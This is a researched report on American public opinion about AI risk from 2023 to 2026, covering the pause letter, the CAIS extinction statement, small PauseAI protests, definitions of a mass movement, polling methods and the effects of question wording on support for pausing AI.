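# Public opinion on AI risk in 2023, and whether there was a mass movement against frontier AI

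## The events of 2023 and what would count as a mass movement

In 2023 the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) became widely debated in public. In polls, most Americans said the technology made them uneasy, and more supported than opposed a pause in developing it, but protests against the leading AI companies were small. The question is whether campaigns against those companies could have drawn broad support, or whether the agreement found in polls was too weak to move people to act. Answering it requires some history, a definition of a mass movement that a sceptic could check, and some knowledge of how polls work.

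### The year in order

OpenAI, a San Francisco company backed by Microsoft, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public for free in late November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to UBS analysts quoted in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach that number. By the time anyone proposed a pause, many people had already encountered the technology as a free and often useful product.

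In March OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, responded with an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The pause letter asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, starting at once and lasting "at least 6 months". If the labs did not agree quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The labs were to use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. FLI added that this did "not mean a pause on AI development in general".

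Over 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the number above 30,000. The best-known signatories were Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Elon Musk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, so roughly nine in ten were neither.

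The number of people who signed FLI's open letter is uncertain. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course, gives more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but FLI's own counter showed 31,810 in 2026. Some people had added false names before the launch and FLI tightened its checks afterwards, which may explain part of the difference. If FLI's figures are right, nearly everyone who signed had done so by the end of March 2023.

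On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not call on the labs to stop anything, which probably helps explain why both the labs' critics and their leaders could sign it.

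The first protests also came in May. *Go mobilize*, a study of what AI campaigners could learn from European protests against genetically modified crops, describes the protests of 2023 as the first public protests against catastrophic AI risks. PauseAI, a new group with a demand much like the letter's, lists gatherings at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May, at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and at Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) reports five people at the Brussels protest. Protest was unfamiliar to people who worried about AI safety, who had traditionally worked from the inside, with labs, research centres and think tanks. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) attributes their caution about campaigning partly to a wish to be taken seriously.

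The British government then held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, while PauseAI protested outside. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised joint research and further summits, but not a pause.

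### Frontier AI and the uses of AI

The governments at Bletchley Park used "frontier" mainly for "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Frontier AI in this sense also includes the work of building more capable models, which the pause letter targeted. In its answers to questions, FLI stressed that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not cover products already on sale.

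Opposing a particular use of AI is different from opposing the training of more powerful models. A nurse may want hospitals to stop using software to set staffing levels without having a view on whether OpenAI should train a larger model, and a programmer may use ChatGPT every day and still want the training runs to stop. Many later demonstrators objected to AI's uses and side effects. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, the energy consumed by data centres and the replacement of workers. When PauseAI marched through London in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a group that concentrates on existing harms, PauseAI UK described the march as a coalition of "historically opposed" interests.

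The boundary between opposition to frontier AI and opposition to particular uses of AI is unclear. FLI's letter raised propaganda and job losses before loss of control over civilisation, and the early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about misinformation, unemployment and the concentration of power at least as readily as about extinction. YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", a vaguer phrase than the letter's. Anger at uses of AI therefore does not prove support for halting frontier AI, though a campaign against frontier AI might recruit people who feel that anger.

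### Opinion, priority and action

Commentators on public opinion often fail to distinguish between holding a view, caring about it more than about other matters, and acting on it. Someone who has never thought about extinction from AI can still sincerely tell a pollster that preventing it should be a global priority. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue is on people's minds and how it ranks against others. The minority who follow an issue closely, and act or vote on it, are its "issue public". A sympathiser is anyone who agrees with a campaign's aims, whether or not they do anything to support it.

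In a June 2023 survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 58% of American adults supported the CAIS statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and that 68% worried about AI's harms in daily life "only a little bit" or not at all. The two figures add up to 126%, so on these estimates at least 26% of adults supported the statement but worried little or not at all about AI's harms in daily life.

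Acting on an opinion is a further step that takes time and money and can be embarrassing. CAIS cited a poll in its press release as a sign of "growing public sentiment". That was a fair description of what people told pollsters, but it didn't show how many of them would write to a legislator, let alone protest in public.

### From a movement to a mass movement

Whether opinion alone can count as a movement depends on the definition. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald defined a social movement as "a set of opinions and beliefs" that favours changing society. By that standard, the polls of 2023 might be enough to show that a movement existed, even without any protests. Diani (1992) quotes this definition in *The concept of social movement*, but adds that McCarthy and Zald were mainly interested in how such beliefs turn into action. Diani's own definition, a synthesis of the leading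 theories, is more demanding. It describes a movement as a network of informal interaction between many individuals, groups or organisations who take part in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity. This excludes a single organisation of any size, an isolated protest, and a coalition that allies form for convenience and drop afterwards.

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly defined social movements by what they do. In *Social Movements, 1768-2004* (Tilly 2004), a movement combines three elements: a campaign, meaning a sustained, organised public effort to press claims on some authority; a repertoire of actions such as rallies, petitions and special-purpose associations; and public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which Tilly abbreviates as WUNC. A one-time petition is not a campaign, and a common outlook among many groups does not make them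 a movement. Tilly's example is the American militias of the 1990s, which trained and prepared for Armageddon but did not combine the three elements. Monitors counted 858 of these militias in 1996. Tilly and Sidney Tarrow wrote in a shorter version, reprinted in the Commons Library's *What is a social movement?*, that "most forms of contentious politics are not social movements".

Tilly also noticed that supporters tend to call themselves a movement. PauseAI describes itself as a "global grassroots movement", which is evidence of its ambition but has to be checked like any other claim. Ebbinghaus (2024) has already used Tilly's definition as a checklist, concluding in *Decoupling social movements from modernity* that the German Peasants' Revolt of 1524 and 1525 met the criteria.

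Neither Tilly nor Diani says how large a movement must be, so "mass" has to be defined separately. In this report, a mass movement is a sustained, organised campaign with a shared demand that draws large numbers of people from beyond its founding circle. This definition gives five tests.

| Test | Evidence that would pass it | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Large crowds, memberships or floods of messages to legislators, by comparison with other causes in the same place and period | High agreement in polls |
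| Breadth | Participants from unions, churches, parents' groups and other circles with no prior tie to AI | Turnout mainly from AI research, the technology industry and existing AI safety groups |
| Duration | Repeated public action over months and years | One letter, or one day of protest |
| Organisation | Several groups with members, local branches and regular contact | One group, or a mailing list |
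| Shared demand | A request that participants hold in common, addressed to someone who could grant it | General unease, or a statement that asks nobody for anything |

Numbers is the hardest test to apply because any cut-off would be arbitrary, but comparing protests helps. The London march of February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called that tiny beside the city's protests for other causes, though it was far larger than PauseAI's protest there the summer before. Signatures also count, since Tilly lists them among the ways movements show numbers, but signing takes less effort than marching.

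Professional staff and outside planning do not disqualify a campaign from being a movement. Tilly argued that movements always depend partly on organisers and that much effort goes into making the result look spontaneous. Quiet spells do not disqualify a campaign either, because in Diani's account a shared identity can sustain a movement through periods without visible protest. That identity is difficult to observe from outside, so a shared demand serves as a rough substitute, though temporary allies can agree on a demand without any sense of belonging together.

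People can sign the same demand for different purposes. Tens of thousands signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through conversations. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope that the pause would happen, and some doubted that it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to alert developers, regulators or the public. The respondents were early, mostly expert signatories who chose to reply, so their answers are weak evidence about the thousands who signed later.

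### How polls are made

Pollsters can survey only a tiny fraction of the roughly 260 million American adults, and how they choose that fraction matters more than its size. For a probability panel, such as the Pew Research Center's, the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from the whole population, invites the people reached to join, and surveys those who accept repeatedly. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who usually sign up on a website and answer questions for small payments. Opt-in polls are quick and cheap, and pollsters relied on them heavily in 2023.

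AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), updated until January 2024, lists 45 surveys, more than half of them from 2023. Their samples range from 805 people in a Monmouth University telephone poll to 20,810 in a YouGov online poll. If a share p of n randomly chosen people gives some answer, the margin of error at the customary 95% confidence level is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an even split, that is 3.5 percentage points with 805 respondents and 0.7 with 20,810. The formula covers only random sampling error. If people who join online panels like technology more than the general public does, a poll of 20,000 of them will still give a wrong answer, despite its small margin of error.

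Pollsters correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting each group to match its share of the population. In a hypothetical poll, graduates make up 70% of the sample but 35% of the population, and 50% of graduates and 60% of other people favour a pause. The raw result is 53% in favour, and weighting raises it to 56.5%.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) extends the idea to many traits at once. For the June 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities sampled 2,407 members of Prolific, an opt-in pool, and accounted for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. These traits form thousands of combinations, most of which matched nobody in the sample. The analysts therefore fitted a statistical model of how each trait relates to the answer, with estimates for groups that had few respondents based partly on data from similar groups. They then predicted the answer for every combination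 and averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of adults with that combination in census data.

No such method can correct for a difference that nobody measured. Rethink Priorities took two precautions. It described the poll to potential participants only as "a survey about current attitudes", so an interest in AI could not have drawn them in. It also tried a second set of weights that included internet use, which gave nearly the same results. The poll still could not reach the roughly 7% of adults who never go online. AI Impacts also warns about some sponsors. It says Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results. It labels the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned several of the questions most favourable to slowing AI down, a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

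## National polls on concern and on slowing AI down

Ten surveys supply most of the evidence on how Americans felt about AI in 2023. Two sampled respondents at random: a telephone poll by Monmouth University (2023) and the panel survey behind the Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). The commercial pollster YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample about the pause letter's proposal on 3 April, days after the letter made the news, and began a smaller, more careful poll the same week. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies the moral standing of AI and animals, ran the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in the summer with a YouGov poll and a press release,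 *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Rethink Priorities polled twice, and AI Impacts lists a further poll by Reuters and the pollster Ipsos.

| Poll | Date in 2023 | Sample | Panel type | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | 26–30 January | 805 adults | Random telephone sample | Monmouth University |
| YouGov, first poll | 3 April | 20,810 adults | Opt-in | YouGov |
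| YouGov, second poll | 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens | Opt-in | YouGov |
| Rethink Priorities, two polls | April and June | 2,444 and 2,407 adults | Opt-in, adjusted with MRP | Rethink Priorities |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 15 May | 4,415 adults | Online | Reuters and Ipsos |
| AIMS, main and supplement | April–May and May–July | 1,169 and 1,099 adults | Several opt-in panels | Sentience Institute |
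| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Opt-in (YouGov) | AIPI, which campaigns for caution |
| Pew Research Center | 31 July–6 August | 11,201 adults | Probability panel | Pew Research Center |

AIPI is the only sponsor in the table that openly campaigns for caution. At its launch it promised to "advocate for a cautious approach" and to use polling to pressure legislators. Anthis and colleagues are not neutral either, since they urge policymakers to put safety first, but they registered their plans before each wave and published all their data, so it would have been hard for them to hide an unfavorable result. AI Impacts suspects Rethink Priorities of having an agenda, but it is hard to see one in the April poll, whose results were often less alarming than those of other pollsters.

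Random samples have weaknesses too. Monmouth polled 805 people and reports a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. The standard formula gives 3.5, but Monmouth's figure also accounts for the precision lost in sampling and weighting. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 300 people.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pew has asked several times, in the same words, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Repeating one question shows change better than comparing different pollsters, because most flaws in the method stay the same. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 38% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, and then to 52% in August 2023, so nearly all of the increase came in the eight months between the last two polls. Over the same three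 polls, the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 15% and then to 10%.

Pew's breakdown suggests that concern did not rise simply because more people had heard of AI. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points to 33%, but those people were less often concerned than people who had heard only a little, both in December (31% against 39%) and in August (47% against 58%). A shift from the second group to the first would by itself have lowered overall concern, but concern rose steeply within both groups.

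Pew's question was about AI in daily life, though, not frontier AI. Respondents were much more relaxed about particular uses. For example, 49% said AI did more to help than to hurt people looking for products and services online, and 15% said the opposite. Opinion also leaned positive on car safety and on people looking after their health. It was strongly negative on privacy, where 53% said AI mostly hurt and 10% said it mostly helped. For each of the eight uses Pew listed, between 35% and 49% were not sure.

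In Monmouth's polls, the share of Americans who were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in April 2015 to 55% in January 2023. Most of the increase was among the very worried, who went from 16% to 25%. Sampling error could produce a difference of about 7 points between the two polls, so the 11-point rise is probably real.

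Answers to Monmouth's other questions hardly changed between 2015 and 2023. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good to society went from 42% to 41%. The share who thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who thought they would hurt the quality of life went from 54% to 56%. This suggests that fear of a catastrophe had spread without people becoming more negative about AI in general. That fear had also spread before GPT-4 and the pause letter, so neither can have caused it. In 1987, 39% had already told Cambridge Reports that they expected more harm than good.

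The AIMS survey included the same questions in late 2021 and in the spring of 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The share who agreed that AI may be harmful to "me personally" rose from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it may harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. Support for banning the development of sentient AI grew less, from 58% to 62%, and the increase narrowly missed the significance threshold that Anthis and colleagues had set after correcting for the number of questions they tested.

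Support for a pause did not visibly grow during 2023. In YouGov's second April poll, 57% supported and 22% opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" when the question included no arguments. According to AI Impacts, YouGov found 56% in favour in June and 58% in late August. The pollster Data for Progress asked likely voters in March and September about a dedicated federal agency for AI, and both times 62% were in favour and 27% against. Pew's jump in concern may have been largely over by April, or people may have grown more concerned without wanting anything different from government. Pew did not poll in between, so its figures can't show which happened.

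### Worry about extinction

The share of Americans who said they feared human extinction from AI varied between polls but was never small. Reuters/Ipsos found that 61% thought AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk. In YouGov's first poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov had asked that question straight after one that quoted the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people into reporting more concern. After comments from the press and on social media, YouGov rebuilt the poll. In the new version, it first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then listed AI beside eight other threats. It also let people call extinction from AI impossible before asking how concerned they were, and moved the question about a pause to the end. The result was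 46% again. AIMS used the original question and got 52%. The level of concern seems fairly stable and not a result of the question order.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might report concern about extinction because it would be terrible, because it seemed likely, or because they were anxious about it, so it asked about likelihood separately. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty. Many of the people who told YouGov they were concerned presumably thought extinction improbable. Concern about an improbable outcome can be rational, as when people insure their houses against fire, but a campaign would be wrong to assume that half the country expected to die from AI.

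Several sponsors polled the exact wording of the CAIS statement, which allows a rare comparison between them. In June, Rethink estimated that 58% supported it. The same month, YouGov found that 55% agreed and 18% disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July, AIPI found that 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. YouGov supplied the respondents for both its own poll and AIPI's, so the kind of panel can't explain the gap between them. But AIPI interviewed voters while YouGov interviewed adults, and the preceding questions may have mattered, since a sponsor can influence results without reporting anything falsely.

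### Pauses, slowdowns, rules and bans

In every poll that proposed a pause, supporters outnumbered opponents, by ratios of about two to one up to five to one. The table shows the main results alongside those for a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Public First, a policy consultancy, polled 2,052 people in March.

| Proposal | Poll in 2023 | For | Against |
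|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | YouGov, 3 April | 69% | 13% |
| The same, in three wordings | YouGov, 7–11 April | 57–61% | 19–22% |
| Pause on some kinds of AI research | Rethink Priorities, April | 51% | 25% |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | AIPI, July | 49% | 25% |
| FDA-style regulator | Monmouth University, January | 55% | 41% |
| FDA-style regulator | Public First, March | 50% | 23% |
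| FDA-style regulator | Rethink Priorities, April | 70% | 21% |

The best-known figure, YouGov's 69% support for a pause, is also the highest YouGov obtained. Of those polled, 41% strongly supported the pause, 28% somewhat supported it, and 18% were not sure. When YouGov asked the same question a few days later, support was 61%. Since two polls by one company can differ by eight points, a gap of that size between different pollsters should not carry much weight. A cautious reading is that between half and two thirds of Americans would say yes to a pause.

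The lowest figure in the table comes from AIPI, although it had the most obvious interest of the sponsors in a high one. Of the four questions about a pause, only AIPI's mentioned legal enforcement. YouGov and Rethink left open who would do the pausing, and Rethink suggested that some respondents may have imagined the companies pausing voluntarily. The pause letter's fallback was a government moratorium, so a campaign based on the letter would eventually have had to defend a compulsory pause, which half the voters in AIPI's poll supported.

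AIPI's most quoted result is about the pace of AI in general. Its press release reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* repeats both numbers. The toplines, the full list of answers that AIPI published and AI Impacts transcribed, show 72% and 12%. The 8% comes from another question, on which 82% preferred to go "slowly and deliberately". The press release also gives two figures, 83% and 86%, for the share who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The relevant answers in the toplines add up to 86%, including 33% who thought it only "somewhat likely".

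These majorities shrink when people can choose to leave the pace as it is. AIPI asked people to choose between slowing down and speeding up. Public First also let them say that AI should continue at around the same pace, and 39% chose that, while 33% wanted it slower and 11% faster. In the AIMS supplement, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% that it was fine, 19% that they were not sure and 2.5% that it was too slow. So between a third and a half of Americans wanted AI to slow down when polls also let them accept the current pace. Few wanted it to go faster, which may matter as much to a campaign for slowing down, because it would have faced little popular opposition from people who wanted acceleration.

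AIMS also suggests that some people may not have held these views firmly. 71% supported government regulation "that slows down AI development", but only 49% had called the pace too fast. At least 22% of the sample therefore supported slowing AI development without having called it too fast. Some may have been unsure and preferred to be careful. Others may have shown acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever it says.

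Polls on banning AI gave sharply different results. In the AIMS supplement, 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% supported a ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. In Public First's March poll, 24% thought "banning new research into AI" was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. A ban on all new research would stop work on medical diagnosis and translation as well as the successors to GPT-4, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI would take away nothing that people already used. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) summarized the year's polls in much the same way, saying that most people supported a pause on some AI development "but not a ban on AI".

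Still, 63% probably overstates considered support for the narrower ban. Anthis and colleagues had told respondents that "robots/AIs" included "virtual copies of human brains" and things "that may exist now or in the future". Roughly seven in ten respondents also supported each of the proposed bans on robot-human hybrids, AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI. People who support every ban on such a list may be expressing distaste for science fiction more than a view about what OpenAI should be allowed to train. The result does show that the goal itself did not repel most people, which was not obvious in advance. Before the 2021 survey, the median forecaster the researchers consulted expected 24% to support a ban on sentient AI, but 58% did.

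More people supported rules for AI than prohibitions. In an Ipsos poll in April, 81% favoured requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, 77% favoured making companies disclose their data sources and training methods, and 74% favoured licensing developers. Support for a new regulator varied more. Monmouth and Rethink both compared it to the FDA, but Rethink found support 15 points higher. Rethink polled online, three months later and after the letter, while Monmouth interviewed people by telephone and recorded "don't know" only if they volunteered it. It is unclear which of these differences mattered. The most popular demand in 2023 was therefore one that many of the labs had said they could accept, and the pause letter's own demand had noticeably less support.

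### Optimism and support for developing AI

There is also good evidence that many Americans were optimistic about AI. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good and 19% expected an even balance. Three months earlier, Monmouth had found only 9% who expected more good than harm. Rethink called this its largest departure from earlier polls and was not sure of the cause. It noted that Monmouth's poll was older and smaller, and had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of something more hostile than a chatbot.

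People who expected AI to do more good were especially likely to oppose a pause. Rethink concluded from this optimism that there might be "little mass appeal for what might be considered more extreme stances". It added that it was describing opinion in April 2023, and that campaigning might change it.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes a YouGov survey of 2,000 adults from June 2018, the usual baseline for later work. Respondents were given a definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn from a list that included translation, spam filters and the diagnosis of skin cancer. They then said how much they supported or opposed "the development of AI". GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% did not know. The examples were mostly harmless and useful, which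 may have raised support.

The same survey asked about machines able to do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical human, which is much closer to what the labs were aiming at by 2023. Support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives the average drop in support as 0.24 points on a five-point scale, which is modest but well outside the margin of error. Americans were therefore less supportive of more powerful AI five years before anyone asked them about pausing it. In 2018, 82% also agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management.

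*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) tracks public opinion through repeated polls. From 2020 to 2022, Jones asked a new sample each week a question much like the 2018 one, and over 82 weeks the average never fell below the midpoint of the scale. Jones resumed polling in April 2024 with an automated system that recruits 11 Americans a day through Prolific and asks whether they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.99 over the first thirty days and 0.46 over the last thirty to the end of May 2026, about halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree". Support seems to have risen until around April 2025 and then fallen by roughly one point a year. Jones calculated that if the fall continued, the average would reach zero in December 2026.

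Jones concludes that rapid progress had "not yet" produced "a desire to pause AI development". That goes beyond the data, because the survey never mentions a pause, and a person can want AI to develop further but also want the labs to stop for six months first. The two series also leave out 2023. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, would inflate support for developing AI here, though it may have inflated support for slowing AI in other polls.

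Jones and Rethink, who produced the results most favourable to AI, both recruited their respondents from Prolific's online volunteers. Rethink found that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI than others, though not by enough to change its estimates much. Jones's sample also underrepresented older people, with only about 5% aged 65 or over. The favourable evidence is probably somewhat too favourable, but it is too large to dismiss. Many Americans who supported a pause were not hostile to AI, and a campaign that required hostility would have lost their support.

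### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

The most recent national poll on the pace of AI is from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 members of a probability panel in late September 2026 and found that 64% of Americans thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

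This appears to be a rise of 15 points from the 49% who called AI development too fast in AIMS in 2023, but most of the difference could come from the answer options. AIMS let people say "not sure", and nearly a fifth did, whereas the three answers in the AP-NORC poll account for about 97% of respondents. If the unsure people in 2023 had divided in the same way as everyone else, the share saying too fast would have been 60%, and the rise would be only about four points. AIMS also used opt-in panels, gave respondents its definition that mentioned robots and copied brains, and asked about AI development in general, while AP-NORC asked about the United States. In both surveys, far more people said AI development was too fast than too slow, but comparing them cannot show how much opinion moved.

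Questions asked in successive polls are again the better guide, and most show that opinion has turned against AI since spring 2025. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise in expected harm may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

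Answers to YouGov's regular question on AI's effects on society moved in the same direction. The share of Americans expecting positive effects fell from 36% in late April 2025 (YouGov's *AI Uses*, 2025) to 26% in January 2026 (YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026). YouGov had found 29% in June 2023, on what seems to be the same question. American opinion therefore appears to have become a little more positive after 2023 and then less positive. The turning point in Jones's daily series also falls in April 2025.

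Other measures have been fairly steady. In March 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Both figures were the same a year later in YouGov's *AI* (2026), while the share who chose "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in October 2025 that 49% of adults saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but 35% thought it that risky for the average American.

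People also have new grievances that have little to do with frontier AI as the pause letter described it. In Jones's survey, people explaining their answers have become much more likely to mention water or electricity. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, 48% of Americans thought new data centres were bad for the country and 22% thought they were good for it. Data centres are easier to oppose than training runs because they are large buildings in particular places.

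The strongest recent poll results on policy come from advocacy groups. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, reported in 2025 that 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Such a pause could last indefinitely, so it is a stronger demand than the six-month pause YouGov asked about in April 2023, but support for it falls within the range YouGov found. The full results also show that a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In June 2026, voters polled for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%, and chose such standards over every other alternative the survey offered.

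In the AP-NORC poll, which had no such sponsor, about eight in ten adults also said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Given both figures, at least about a fifth of Americans wanted the government to act and trusted neither party to do it well.

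## Experiments on question wording and on messages

Support for a pause ranged from 49% to 69% in the 2023 polls. Some of that spread may come from how pollsters asked, and an experiment is the most reliable way to measure how much. In a survey experiment, the pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, or randomly selects some to read something first. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a gap too large for chance must come from the wording or the reading material. Comparing separate polls is much less informative because they usually also differ in date, sample and earlier questions.

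### Wordings of the pause question

Among the main pause polls of 2023, only YouGov's second one contained an experiment. YouGov randomly gave its 1,000 respondents one of three wordings. The first simply asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The second repeated the wording of the first poll, which began by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity.'" The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively.

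| Poll in April 2023 | What respondents read first | For | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |

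With about 333 people per wording, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly seven points between two groups. The four-point gap is therefore no evidence of an effect, though the experiment could have missed a real effect of five points. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to matter little, "at least for the wording tested". That qualification matters because all three versions described the pause in the same vague words and differed only in the arguments around it.

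The two YouGov polls can be compared because both included the original wording, although the comparison is not an experiment. Support fell by eight points between them, which is more than the gap between any two of the three wordings and probably too much to be chance. One possible reason is that the letter was fresh news on 3 April. Another is question order. The first poll asked about the pause after a question on AI overtaking human intelligence, and the second asked about it after a series of questions on human extinction, though those might have been expected to raise support.

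Neither explanation is fully convincing, because the Sentience Institute used the same wording in the supplement to its AIMS survey between May and July, when the letter was no longer news, and again found 69% support. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), which reports the supplement's results, shows that 66% still supported a pause when the question quoted only the letter's critics. Both versions were in the same questionnaire, so some people may have repeated their first answer, but the one-sided argument against the letter did not turn many people against a pause.

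Rethink Priorities found the lower figure of 51% with a question that mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and gave the other side's view. It thought this more neutral framing might explain the difference. The YouGov experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since mentioning critics there changed support by one point. Rethink's neutral option doesn't explain much either. About 24% of its respondents took no side, against 20% or 21% in the YouGov experiment, and more of its respondents were opposed. The remaining possible explanations are the sample, which came from Prolific's volunteers, and smaller wording changes, such as asking about AI "research" instead of "development". No one can separate these causes after the fact. In all five rows of the table, though, at least two thirds of the people who took a side were in favour.

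### Opposite statements

Acquiescence could also have inflated many of the year's results. It matters most when a survey asks people to agree or disagree with a series of statements that all favor the same position. A pollster can check for it by including a statement and its opposite, as the AIMS supplement did. One of its statements was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and another was identical except that "oppose" replaced "support".

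71% agreed with the statement of support, and 37% agreed with the statement of opposition. Respondents could choose between three degrees of agreement, three of disagreement and "no opinion", with no neutral midpoint. If everyone had answered consistently, the two percentages would have added up to no more than 100%. They add up to 108%, so if the same people answered both, at least 8% must have agreed with both. The overlap could be as high as 37%, if everyone who agreed with the statement of opposition also agreed with the statement of support.

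| Pattern of answers | If the overlap was as small as possible | If the overlap was as large as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed only with the statement of support | 63% | 34% |
| Agreed only with the statement of opposition | 29% | 0% |
| Agreed with both | 8% | 37% |
| Disagreed with both | 0% | 29% |

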